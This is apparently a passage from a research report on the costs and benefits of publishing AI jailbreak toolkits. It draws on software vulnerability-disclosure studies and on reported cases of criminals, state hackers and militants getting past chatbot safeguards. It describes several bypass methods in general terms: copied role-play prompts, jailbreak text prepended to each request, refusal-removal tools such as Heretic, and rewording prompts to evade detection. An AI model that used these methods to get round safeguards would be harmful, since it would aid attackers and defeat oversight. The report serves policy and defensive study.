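Bilge and Dumitras had far more data because they worked at Symantec, an antivirus company with records from 11 million real computers. They started with malicious files that exploited known flaws and searched the download history to see when each file had first appeared. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them, including 11 that nobody had previously known were used this way. The attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average. Most were narrowly targeted, and for 15 of the 18 flaws, they reached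 fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. The upper figure is highly uncertain because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, so some of the jump may come from the change in what they counted. The sample also contains only flaws that attackers had already found, so it can't show what happens when only the finder knows about a flaw. The study can't separate the effect of announcing a flaw from that of releasing an exploit either, because it has public exploit dates for only four of the flaws, all within a day of the announcement.

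*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that became public immediately (full disclosure) with flaws whose finders told vendors first. The study used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more of the potential targets.

However, the total number of attacks was about the same under full and limited disclosure. In an article for LSE Business Review, the two researchers explain that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They take this as a sign that firms had put countermeasures in place earlier, and they decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the alerts record attacks, not countermeasures. An equal number of attacks also needn't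 mean equal harm, since attacks that arrive before most firms have defences are more likely to succeed.

### Exploit code and the problem of cause

Attackers who learn of a flaw from an announcement still have to work out how to exploit it. Published exploit code saves them that work. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,807 flaws and found that only about 4.1% had public exploit code within a year. Where code did appear, the median delay was two days, but the mean was 91 because a minority of exploits took many months.

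Kenna Security, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, commissioned two reports from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, that compared the timing of exploit code, patches and attacks. *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) followed 473 flaws published in 2019 that attackers used. Attacks came 47 days earlier on average when the exploit code appeared before the patch. *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) extended the analysis to almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, and the gap grew to 98 days. The second report warns against reading much into the increase, because the gap widens as flaws are tracked for longer.

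Volume 7 also tested the arguments that releasing exploits early makes organisations fix their systems faster and helps security companies detect attacks. Organisations took 63 days on average to fix their systems when the exploit came first and 53 when the patch came first. Detection signatures, the patterns that security software looks for, also tended to arrive later when the exploit came first.

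These results count against early release, but Kenna Security measured how quickly customers fixed their systems, whereas supporters of full disclosure mainly wanted vendors to write patches faster. The earlier research that Arora and colleagues cite suggests that disclosure did speed up vendors' patches.

Volume 7 compares flaws with and without public exploit code, regardless of when the code was released. Among flaws that attackers used, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, spread across six times as many organisations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publishing code, because exploit writers and criminals are both drawn to flaws in widely used products that give an attacker a lot of control. Householder and colleagues found that some categories of flaw were much more likely than others to get public exploit code.

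Of all the flaws in Kenna's data, 6.5% had public exploit code, 3.7% came under attack, and 1.3% had both. So attackers used about 20% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of those without, roughly an eightfold difference. But almost two thirds of the flaws that attackers used had no known public code, so withholding code is not enough by itself to prevent attacks.

Attacks can also lead to the early publication of an exploit. When criminals are already using a flaw, someone may capture their exploit and publish it before the vendor has a patch ready. Measurement is also a problem, because security companies can use public exploit code to improve their detection, which makes attacks on those flaws more likely to show up in the data.

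Volume 6 acknowledged that confounding factors might explain part of its result. Volume 7 claims to have ruled out every other hypothesis, but it tested only two. In one useful check, it looked only at flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, and the ratio rose from 15 to almost 30. That makes it less likely that the type of flaw explains the gap, but the popularity of the affected product still could.

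Arora and colleagues included the availability of exploit code in their regression and found no significant effect. This is weak evidence that exploit code is harmless, because their model already had separate terms for nearly all the attacked flaws, leaving just one for the exploit variable to account for.

A clean experiment would require releasing exploits for a random half of newly found flaws, which no responsible researcher would do. On the available evidence, publishing an exploit early probably brings attacks forward, perhaps by weeks or months. The fifteenfold ratio probably overstates the effect of the code itself, and nobody knows by how much. The data all come from 2020 or earlier, before AI models could do much of the work of turning a description into working code.

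### The dispute over open-source attack tools

An exploit for one flaw becomes less useful as people install the patch. General attack tools stay useful longer. Security testers and criminals both use them to enter networks, steal passwords or control machines remotely. Jailbreak toolkits are more like these tools than like single exploits, because someone can keep adding new attacks to the same software.

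The argument over publishing such tools intensified in 2019, when the security researcher Andrew Thompson wrote that their unrestricted release had "no viable justification". A reply, *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), criticized him for offering almost no solutions and repeating old disputes over encryption and export controls. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (scriptjunkie, 2019) collected the main arguments. Critics said that free tools gave attackers disposable capabilities that were hard to trace. Supporters said that the tools exposed insecure settings and gaps in detection, and that newcomers learned security work by writing them.

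Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, thought both sides had very little evidence. For his *VB2020* paper (Litvak, 2020), he built software that compiled public attack libraries in many different ways and searched malware for the resulting code patterns. He checked 80 projects against thousands of samples already linked to particular groups, according to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020). He added 29 script-based tools from security companies' published reports.

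Attackers at every skill level used public code in their malware. The most popular projects were libraries for running code inside another program's memory and tools for controlling a machine remotely. *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* (Litvak, 2020) names five groups that used the same memory library, including Lazarus, which the US government links to North Korea, and the criminal operation Trickbot.

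The groups had different reasons for using public code. According to The Daily Swig, the least skilled pasted code they barely understood, while more capable criminals adapted it to save money. Turla, a sophisticated espionage group, used the public tool Metasploit for two years to make its initial break-ins. Metasploit appealed to such a group because it offered anonymity as well as convenience. If an attempt failed, investigators found only a tool that anybody could have used.

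Litvak's map shows who adopted which tools, but not which attacks would have failed without them. Turla could presumably have written its own software. A criminal gang with less money might have bought something similar, launched fewer attacks or given up. Litvak doubted the value of the full-featured remote-control tools, but said that nobody had hard data on the benefits.

Defenders of publication reply that a known tool is easier to catch, and Litvak's work supports them. Attackers often delete telltale text from borrowed code, but the compiled instructions are harder to disguise, and few legitimate programs contain them. In June 2020, Intezer searched for code from one public library and found many Lazarus samples that almost no antivirus product had detected. *Malware gangs love open source* (2020) reports that Litvak also advised toolmakers to make their code easy to fingerprint.

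The advantage can wear off once attackers notice it. BI.ZONE's *Hackers favor uncommon pentest tools over malware* (2024) found that 12% of the attacks in the company's data involved tools made for authorised testing. The attackers were replacing popular tools with obscure ones, such as Havoc, because security products were less likely to detect them. Havoc is also open source, so defenders can study it, but publication only helps them if they do.

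### What carries over to jailbreaks

Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes how ideas from computer security shaped the 2019 debate over OpenAI's decision to delay releasing the full GPT-2 language model. The comparison with software security only partly applies to jailbreaks.

The pressure that published exploits put on software vendors carries over well to AI companies. An AI company can ignore a private report as easily as a software vendor could, and public embarrassment might change its priorities. But the embarrassment doesn't require a working attack, so publishing a score gets much of the benefit of full disclosure with less risk. FAR.AI named the companies with weak safeguards and kept the successful transcripts private, much as Project Zero now names a vendor and product without explaining the flaw.

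A disclosure deadline for a software vulnerability works best when there is a clear date after which an updated system is safe. Jailbreak fixes are usually partial, so there may be no such date, and Kenna's comparison of exploits released before and after the patch has no exact equivalent for jailbreaks. Delay still helps if the company uses the time to block related attacks, but the end of an embargo is weaker evidence that publication is safe than it is in software.

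In Kenna's data, organisations needed 97 days to fix half of their vulnerable systems even when the patch came before the exploit. A company that hosts its own AI model can change the safeguards on its servers without waiting for customers to install anything, which removes much of the reason for Project Zero's extra 30 days. Deployers that stay on an older version or run their own filters still face something like the supply-chain delay that Willis describes.

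Attackers can examine a software patch to find the flaw it repairs, which may explain why attacks came sooner when a patch accompanied the announcement of a flaw. People attacking a hosted AI model have much less to examine. They can see that a prompt has stopped working, but not the new filter or training data. An AI company can therefore fix a jailbreak quietly with less risk of revealing it.

Coordinated disclosure is hardest when a flaw affects many vendors, as jailbreaks usually do. McDaniel and his co-authors studied two years of internet scanning traffic and the exploitation of 63 threats, and concluded that coordinated disclosure across diverse vendors was less effective than people had thought. A jailbreak researcher can tell all the affected companies at once, but how long everyone waits then depends heavily on the slowest one.

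Of the lessons from software security, withholding the code carries over least to jailbreaks. Turning a description of a software flaw into a working exploit takes skill and time, so it makes sense to publish the description and withhold the code. For a simple jailbreak, the description may be all an attacker needs, and AI agents can quickly rebuild many of the more complicated methods. The fifteenfold difference Kenna found between flaws with and without public code, whatever its cause, is therefore a poor guide to what withholding jailbreak code would achieve.

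An AI company is better placed than most software vendors to catch known attacks, because every prompt to a hosted model passes through its servers. It can download the open toolkits and look for their standard prompts, which will catch people who run a toolkit unchanged, like the least skilled groups in Litvak's study. More careful attackers will reword the prompts, just as malware authors delete telltale text, so the company also needs to recognise the underlying method.

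Bilge and Dumitras found that attackers had used some software flaws for months or years before anyone disclosed them. Attackers may also know a jailbreak before a red team publishes it. Most of the techniques in FAR.AI's toolkit came from public sources, and publishing those again gives attackers little help.

Researchers in software security could measure the effect of publishing exploits by counting attacks, using honeypots, antivirus records and sensors on thousands of company networks. Most of the comparable evidence for hosted AI models is in the providers' private logs, and an open-weight model running on a private computer may leave no log that anyone else can inspect.

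## Evidence of misuse of jailbreak tools

AI companies, security firms and researchers have described criminals, state hackers and militants bypassing AI safeguards or trying to. Most of these accounts reveal little about where the jailbreak came from. The source matters to a red team deciding what to publish, because keeping its work secret could not have stopped a criminal who copied a prompt from social media or wrote one alone. The table sorts the main cases by the source of the tool.

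| Source of the tool | Main cases | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A defensive red team's toolkit | None confirmed | None |
| Public posts | State hackers who pasted published prompts into Google's Gemini | Google's own records |
| Criminals' own work | The Storm-2139 network, the forum seller Trim, the paid chatbot Kriminal | A lawsuit, the seller's posts, the website's code |
| No jailbreak needed | The paid chatbot Luciferus, models altered with the Heretic software | A test by researchers, download counts |
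| Unknown | Boko Haram members who trained in jailbreaking | Interviews with former members |

None of these cases is confirmed to have involved a defensive red team's toolkit. To confirm that one did, an investigator would need evidence such as a copy of garak or PyRIT on an attacker's server, or prompts in a provider's logs that match a red team's private library. This section covers only prominent cases, so there may be a confirmed use in a less well-known one.

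### Copied public jailbreaks

Some attackers copy jailbreaks from the internet. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) examined the prompts that government-backed hackers and propagandists had entered into Gemini. The hackers came from groups in more than 20 countries. In a handful of cases, they pasted in a publicly available jailbreak and added their own request, such as basic instructions to write malware. Gemini refused these requests. One group asked for code to flood a website with traffic and abandoned the session after Gemini refused.

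These attempts show that posted jailbreaks reach state hackers, but their failure offers limited reassurance. Companies tend to block the best-known prompts first, and Google studied only its own chatbot. Copied jailbreaks could work on other models, as one did when Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tried it on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Google also looked for groups it already tracked, so its sample would not include an unknown criminal who succeeded with a copied prompt.

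Google illustrated the practice with a prompt from an independent jailbreaker's collection on GitHub. Some people who post jailbreaks say they are exposing weak safeguards, so whether such a collection counts as red-team work depends partly on the definition. Even if it does count, this is not a confirmed case of hackers misusing red-team work, because Google doesn't say that the hackers used that collection.

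APT42, an Iranian state-backed group, asked Gemini to help prepare material for training a red team to use AI tools in its operations. Google thought the group was researching how to use AI for attacks. The request suggests that claiming to do red-team work is weak evidence of good intentions, but it doesn't show that the group had anyone's jailbreak toolkit.

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that hackers linked to China and North Korea were still jailbreaking models with basic role-play prompts when looking for software flaws. Google saw no breakthrough in early 2026 that let attackers bypass the core security of the leading models. Attackers may not have needed one, because a request to find flaws in a router looks much the same whether it comes from a security tester or a spy.

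Google's latest update, from 16 November 2026, is mainly about attackers automating attacks by moving from basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work together. Mancini (2026) reported in The Hill that some of these frameworks monitor software updates, work out which flaw a patch repaired, and build an attack on it without human involvement. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said the attacks exploit unfixed problems faster and don't rely on groundbreaking methods. Such a framework still needs a model that will carry out these tasks, so the attacker might use a jailbreak, divide the job into harmless-looking steps, or choose a model without safeguards.

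### Jailbreaks that criminals make themselves

Microsoft has given an unusually detailed account of a network it calls Storm-2139, because it had to set out its allegations in court. It filed a civil suit in the US in December 2024 and in February 2025 named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the network collected customers' access keys that had leaked onto public websites, used them to enter AI services, including Microsoft's own, and changed what the services would do. The network then allegedly resold the access with instructions for making harmful content, such as non-consensual sexual images of celebrities.

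Microsoft grouped the network's members into those who created the tools, those who adapted and supplied them, and those who used them. The users didn't need to know how to jailbreak anything, because others supplied the tools. Microsoft maintains the PyRIT toolkit, so its investigators were probably better than most at recognising it. They attributed the software to the defendants, which is mild evidence against any role for PyRIT, although a company would have little reason to publicise a criminal use of its own product.

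The forum member known as Trim went from teaching jailbreaks to offering a product in about three months. Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, traced this Russian-speaking criminal's posts for the security company Cato Networks. On 13 March 2026, Trim posted a guide to getting malware out of Anthropic's Claude Opus, with six named methods and a list of other models to try if Claude refused. (Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, dates the post to 31 March.)

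On 21 June, Trim introduced AI Pentest Checker, which scans websites for weaknesses. Trim said it uses Claude Opus 4.8 to look for serious flaws and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5 to write reports. Trim also said the instructions for Opus 4.8 came from a leaked set belonging to a newer model, Claude Fable 5. The product also contains fourteen conventional scanning tools, including several open-source projects that security testers use every day. These tools would presumably find many flaws without any AI model.

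The evidence falls well short of supporting Maor's presentation of Trim as a blueprint for the whole criminal underground. Most of it comes from Trim's own posts, and someone building a reputation on a criminal forum has good reason to exaggerate. One other member replied in detail and confirmed the methods. But in June, Trim was still giving free access to the first fifty testers and looking for partners to help make money from the product, and Maor identifies no paying customer or victim. It is also unclear whether Trim invented the six methods. They could have come from research papers, other forums or experiment, and the posts alone don't show which.

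Other sellers offer a chatbot instead of a guide. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by the security company ThreatDown, investigates Kriminal, a website that advertises an AI with no guardrails to criminals and claims that the AI is not a jailbreak of somebody else's model. ThreatDown found the suppliers' names in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Kriminal rents xAI's Grok for most of its work and gets models from Mistral and Meta through a reseller. It also offers Anthropic's Claude, but the code doesn't show how it gets access. The jailbreak is a single block of text that the site adds to each request.

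The code is good evidence of what Kriminal sells, but there is much less evidence that criminals use it. ThreatDown calls it one of the most popular tools in the criminal AI market. Kriminal's own site lists more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. The most expensive subscription costs $99 and allows about 1,800 messages a month, so one heavy subscriber could have sent that many in about ten months. If the figures are accurate, most people apparently tried the service briefly and left.

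Kriminal's business model is common. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found that by the end of 2025 the market was consolidating around sellers of jailbroken commercial models, despite repeated claims of independent models. Cato had earlier found that new versions of WormGPT, a well-known criminal chatbot, were adaptations of existing models, according to The Record. The trade can be profitable on a small scale. One service in an academic study summarised in *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed* earned more than $28,000 in two months.

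Criminals also use jailbreaks without selling them. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a lone Russian-speaking operator who ran a political Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers. From September 2025, the operator used a jailbroken Gemini to help write posts, set up servers and guess victims' passwords. PromptSpy, a malicious Android program, includes a prompt in its code that was meant to get past Gemini's safety filters. The program then queries Gemini for instructions on operating the victim's phone. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PromptSpy.

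PromptSpy is unusual because investigators could read the jailbreak in the malware itself, but Google doesn't explain where the developers got the idea for it. A short prompt rarely contains anything comparable to the long stretches of compiled code that Litvak used to match malware to public attack libraries.

### Boko Haram's training

The most serious reports of jailbreaking come from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees said both of the group's main factions used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They described getting help with designing explosive devices, repairing weapons, and planning and reviewing attacks.

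The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* says that ISIS has reportedly offered training in jailbreaking since 2023 and taught Boko Haram commanders how to get past safety filters. Both factions set up dedicated AI units. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's conclusion that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards".

Interviews can reveal what company records miss, such as classes held in person and answers passed on by word of mouth, but they are weaker evidence of what a chatbot wrote and whether it was correct. Former members may misremember, or exaggerate how advanced their group was. Some of the help may not have required a jailbreak. ASIS International mentions fighters who used AI to work out how to get motorcycles across defensive trenches, and a chatbot might well answer that question if the user left out the purpose.

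Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the study to show that malicious users are already abusing the leading models. They note that some former members were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. This willingness counts against the argument that nobody who wants such weapons would think of asking a chatbot, though it doesn't show that the former members were able to use them.

The accounts of the study don't identify where the trainers learned their methods. Public posts seem the most likely source, since they are free and easy to find, but the trainers could also have developed the methods themselves. If the knowledge spreads through classes, investigators may never find a file to trace.

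### Models that need no jailbreak

Attackers often get useful help from a hosted model without any jailbreak. In Google's 2025 sample, attackers mostly used Gemini for the same things as other users, such as translation, research and fixing code. A safeguard that refused all such requests would make the product far less useful for everyone else.

An attacker can use a model without safeguards for requests that a hosted model would refuse. On 24 August 2026, researchers at the security company Sophos found an advertisement on a hacking forum for Luciferus, a subscription chatbot. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the seller promoted it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Its appeal is that it can keep working for longer than a jailbreak, because no vendor can patch the seller's copy.

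The seller of Luciferus claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't verify this and thought, with low confidence, that Luciferus was built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. When Sophos researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer, it gave them the code with an explanation in Russian. They didn't run the code. The test shows that Luciferus will answer a malicious request, but not that the answer works or that anyone has used it in an attack.

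People who don't want to pay can remove a model's refusals themselves. In 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety company, investigated Heretic, a free refusal-removal tool on GitHub. Landymore reports in *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes* that using Heretic takes little expertise and no specialist hardware. The investigators stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 gave them instructions for a chemical attack, wrote a virus for stealing card details, and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

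Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in late 2025, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. These figures show how available such models are, but they don't measure misuse, because one person can download many models, automated systems download them too, and many users want an unrestricted model for fiction or for questions that the original refused unnecessarily. The dangerous answers in the investigation came from the investigators' own tests.

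Google told the newspaper that all open models face this problem and that it carefully evaluates its own before release. Those evaluations may keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model, but they can't stop someone from altering the model later.

Heretic is a rare case of a popular tool that can be traced to published safety research. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a small internal change could stop open-weight models from refusing while largely preserving their other abilities. They released their code and argued that their work added little risk, because people could already remove safeguards by retraining a model. Weidmann credits their paper as a basis for Heretic.

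That argument was correct about what was possible in 2024, but it left out convenience. Retraining a model takes some knowledge and preparation, whereas Heretic removes refusals automatically. It is hard to judge how much responsibility falls on the paper, since other programmers had their own versions of the method before Heretic appeared. Heretic is also a refusal-removal tool, so it would not count as a defensive jailbreak toolkit even if someone confirmed an attack that used it.

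These substitutes limit what a criminal would gain from a stolen jailbreak toolkit. Someone who wants simple malware can get it from an altered open-weight model on a private computer, without risking a ban. The toolkit remains valuable to someone who needs the most capable hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives weak evidence that the best-defended models are harder to abuse. Its misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models. However, Fable became generally available only in June, and access to Mythos is restricted, so attackers had less opportunity to abuse them.

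### Parallels from security testing

Attackers have clearly adopted AI tools made for testing ordinary computer systems. This is a close parallel to jailbreak-toolkit misuse but not an example of it, because the tools look for weaknesses in networks and websites rather than in a model's safeguards.

HexStrike AI is an open-source framework that lets a language model operate conventional security tools. In September 2025, shortly after its release, the security company Check Point found people on criminal forums discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix products. These discussions are weak evidence of real attacks, but Google later analysed a suspected Chinese state-linked hacker who used HexStrike and another AI testing tool, Strix, against a Japanese technology company and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia.

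Google listed Xanthorox, a criminal product, among the underground services that claim to be independent models. Tom's Hardware quotes Google's finding that Xanthorox actually combined commercial models with open-source tools, including HexStrike AI. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI agents carried out much of the attack. It now says that public frameworks like PentAGI give anyone who downloads them much of the same tooling.

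The open jailbreak toolkits are just as easy to download, but similar reports about them are missing. One plausible reason is that HexStrike does work that a hacker wants done, whereas a jailbreak toolkit only helps the hacker get a model to cooperate. One working prompt may be enough for that, and running thousands of tests would attract attention. Another possible reason is that investigators can find HexStrike on a server used in an attack, but may have no comparable place to look for garak.

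Investigators can also mistake research for crime. In August 2025, the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). Researchers at New York University then explained that PromptLock was their prototype, which they had uploaded during testing to VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware. No criminal had used it in an attack. A count of AI attacks that included PromptLock would have been wrong, and the error came to light only because the researchers explained what it was.

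### Why confirmed cases would be hard to find

AI companies such as Google and Anthropic can study only the people who use their own models. If an attacker tries a toolkit on three companies' models and succeeds on the third, the first two companies may record only refused requests. Anthropic also says that it publishes the most notable and novel cases it finds rather than typical misuse, so these cases cannot show how common each type of tool is.

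Even an AI company with access to usage logs may attribute misuse to the wrong customer. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Google describes state-linked hackers who tried to register premium accounts automatically, or pooled several accounts behind one connection. These practices spread a toolkit's requests over many apparent users and make account bans less effective.

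Services like Kriminal hide their customers in a similar way. As ThreatDown points out, the hosting company sees web traffic, the payment processor sees a payment, and each model provider sees only the requests it receives, so none of them sees the whole business.

The origin of a toolkit is harder still to establish. The software runs on the attacker's computer, so the AI company sees only the prompts. Even if the company recognises some of them, they could equally have come from a research paper, a forum post or another toolkit, because many toolkits draw on the same published techniques. A large volume of requests is also weak evidence that someone is using a jailbreak toolkit. Google observed the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts, but the group was using them to analyse software flaws and test exploits, not to test Gemini's safeguards.

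Many of the published accounts come from companies that sell protection against attacks, including Cato, Sophos, ThreatDown and Trend Micro. This gives them a reason to investigate thoroughly, but also to present each discovery as the start of a trend. ThreatDown's article on Kriminal has a banner warning readers that they have six months to prepare. AI companies have a different bias, because they benefit much more from reporting that they caught an attacker than from reporting that one succeeded for months.

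The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has misused a defensive toolkit. Suppose investigators had a 5% chance of identifying and publicising each case of misuse, independently of the others. Twenty cases would then have about a 36% chance of producing no public report (0.95²⁰), and a hundred cases would have less than a 1% chance. The absence of reports would then be good evidence against widespread misuse, but not against a few incidents. If the chance of detecting and publicising each case were 0.5%, a hundred cases would have about a 60% chance of producing no report. Nobody knows the real figure, and it surely varies. It is probably highest for people who run an open toolkit unchanged against a hosted model, and lowest for a thief who takes a few prompts from a private library and uses each once.

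## Whether release helps or harms

There are no confirmed attacks using published jailbreak toolkits, so the damage from releasing them can't be measured. Both sides of the debate therefore have to reason from who would use a toolkit, what they could do with it, and how soon defenders could respond.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information that may "cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Several of Bostrom's types fit the contents of a toolkit. A prompt that works is a data hazard, because an attacker needs its exact details. A general account of why models fall for a technique is an idea hazard, because a capable reader could work out the details. A table showing which techniques succeed most often is an attention hazard, because even if every technique in it is already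 public, it draws attackers' attention to the most effective ones. Information that poses a hazard may still be worth publishing, since it may help defenders more than attackers.

### Weighing attackers against defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) gives a way to compare the two effects. Publication helps attackers only if they can understand and apply the method and would not have discovered it themselves or learned it from other attackers. Those who gain most are therefore skilled enough to use the method but not to discover it, a range the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone".

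The size of that zone depends on what the researcher releases. An insight helps experts who were close to finding it. Code mostly helps less skilled people, because experts could write it themselves from the paper. Some exploits are so easy to run that the zone includes people with almost no skill, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "script kiddie" case. A toolkit with stored prompts, connectors and a judge is close to that case. A paper that only describes a method used to be much further from it, but coding agents that can rebuild attacks have narrowed the difference.

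Defenders gain from publication if they didn't already know about the problem, if more people start working on it, if an effective fix exists, and if the fix can reach everyone who is exposed. Software flaws tend to meet these conditions because a vendor can often write a complete patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, so most building owners could do little in response, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

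A jailbreak of a hosted model is closer to the software flaw, because the provider can fix it, although usually only in part. A jailbreak of an open-weight model is worse than the master keys, because the person who would have to install the fix may be the attacker.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. Their main reason applies poorly to jailbreaks because it concerns AI that exploits social habits. For example, a cloned voice might persuade an employee to obey a fake chief executive, and no company can patch people's trust in a familiar voice. Another of their reasons applies better. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers and are often the most likely to discover a method independently, so they learn less from publication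 than everybody else does.

They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Since every researcher could say this, they think each should ask what rule the whole field should follow. Their reasoning is persuasive when several groups hold a finding and none has released it. They would also ignore the argument that a paper adds little to existing literature, but ignoring it seems to go too far. A rule adopted today can't withdraw prompts that have been on public forums for years, and a toolkit built from those prompts gives attackers convenience more than knowledge.

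### What defenders gain from release

Published attacks let outsiders check a company's claims about its own safeguards, which is useful because a developer's own tests can miss flaws. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) reports that over a decade of research into making AI systems resist attack, many defences seemed effective when their inventors tested them, but later evaluations showed that most of them were flawed. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) finds that even a careful evaluation can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

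A government institute or an approved laboratory can test a model privately, without publishing the attacks. However, someone has to choose the testers, and a company that chooses its own may prefer friendly ones. A public toolkit lets critics repeat the test even if no company would approve them. This argument for release is strongest for the software and scoring rules, which critics need to see how a company got its result. It is weaker for new prompts, since critics can often use old ones to show that a safeguard fails.

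Publication can also put pressure on companies that ignore private reports. In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) found that a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier still worked on many leading models. They developed a more general version, which worked on nearly all the models they tested, and reported it to several companies. Some never replied, and others said such flaws fell outside their bounty programmes.

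That experience explains why researchers lose patience with private reports, but it is poor evidence that publication works, because many companies still hadn't blocked the original method seven months after it became public. A forum post may be too easy to miss, though, and a named report with press coverage might have got a faster response.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a case in which pressure apparently did work. Anthropic lets anyone report cyber jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and publish them at an agreed time, but its programme for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks is much more restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure from the US government, which had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities, and not to a published attack.

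Small deployers have the most to gain from free tools. A regional bank that offers a chatbot is unlikely to have a red team, but it can run an open toolkit in an afternoon. A similar argument arose when OpenAI released two free safety classifiers, which screen prompts and answers against a written policy. In *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025), Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute said the classifiers would probably be useful to small enterprises that couldn't train their own. He expected sharing defences to cause some short-term pain but make them stronger in the long run. David Krueger, a professor at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, warned that the release would also make it easier to develop ways around such classifiers.

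Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined jailbreakers would succeed anyway. Trager's group had recently stumbled on a method that bypassed the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. Trager therefore thought it useful to give developers something that would stop less determined people. This argument supports releasing a filter but not an attack toolkit, because a free toolkit would equip the casual attackers a filter is meant to stop.

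The benefit to a small deployer also depends on what it can do with the results. The bank can add a filter, restrict what its chatbot discusses or switch to another model, but it can't retrain a model that belongs to someone else. Old attacks are enough to guide most of those decisions, because a bank whose chatbot fails against a two-year-old prompt doesn't need a newer one to know that it should make changes.

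### What attackers gain from release

A toolkit lowers the skill an attacker needs, though by less if it only packages public techniques. A ranking of the most effective combinations would help attackers more, because it would give a novice much of the judgement that made FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks much more successful than its random ones.

Defenders of release can reply that a provider will recognise the toolkit's standard prompts. This doesn't help if the novice uses a provider that doesn't monitor for them, or runs an open-weight model locally.

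An organisation also can't take back a toolkit once it has published it, so when it is unsure, it has a reason to wait and keep the option of publishing later. This makes sense as long as it uses the delay to learn something, such as whether the affected companies have a fix. But if attackers already know the method, delay leaves deployers who haven't heard of it exposed for longer.

A jailbreak developed on an open-weight model might also work on a hosted model whose maker is slow to respond. That is a larger danger than the jailbreak's permanent effect on the open-weight model, which nobody can patch, because people who hold a copy can already strip out its refusals.

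Finally, if a test's prompts are public, a company can train its model to refuse them and get a better score without making the model much safer. This can happen unintentionally, because public prompts easily end up in training data.

Some filters score far better on familiar material than on new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used filter from Meta, on 100 harmful requests, first plain and then disguised with each of three known jailbreak techniques that the filter hadn't seen in training. LlamaGuard blocked 72% of the plain requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the disguised ones. This shows that a good result on plain requests reveals little about how well a filter blocks jailbreaks, though it doesn't show that Meta trained the filter to pass a particular test.

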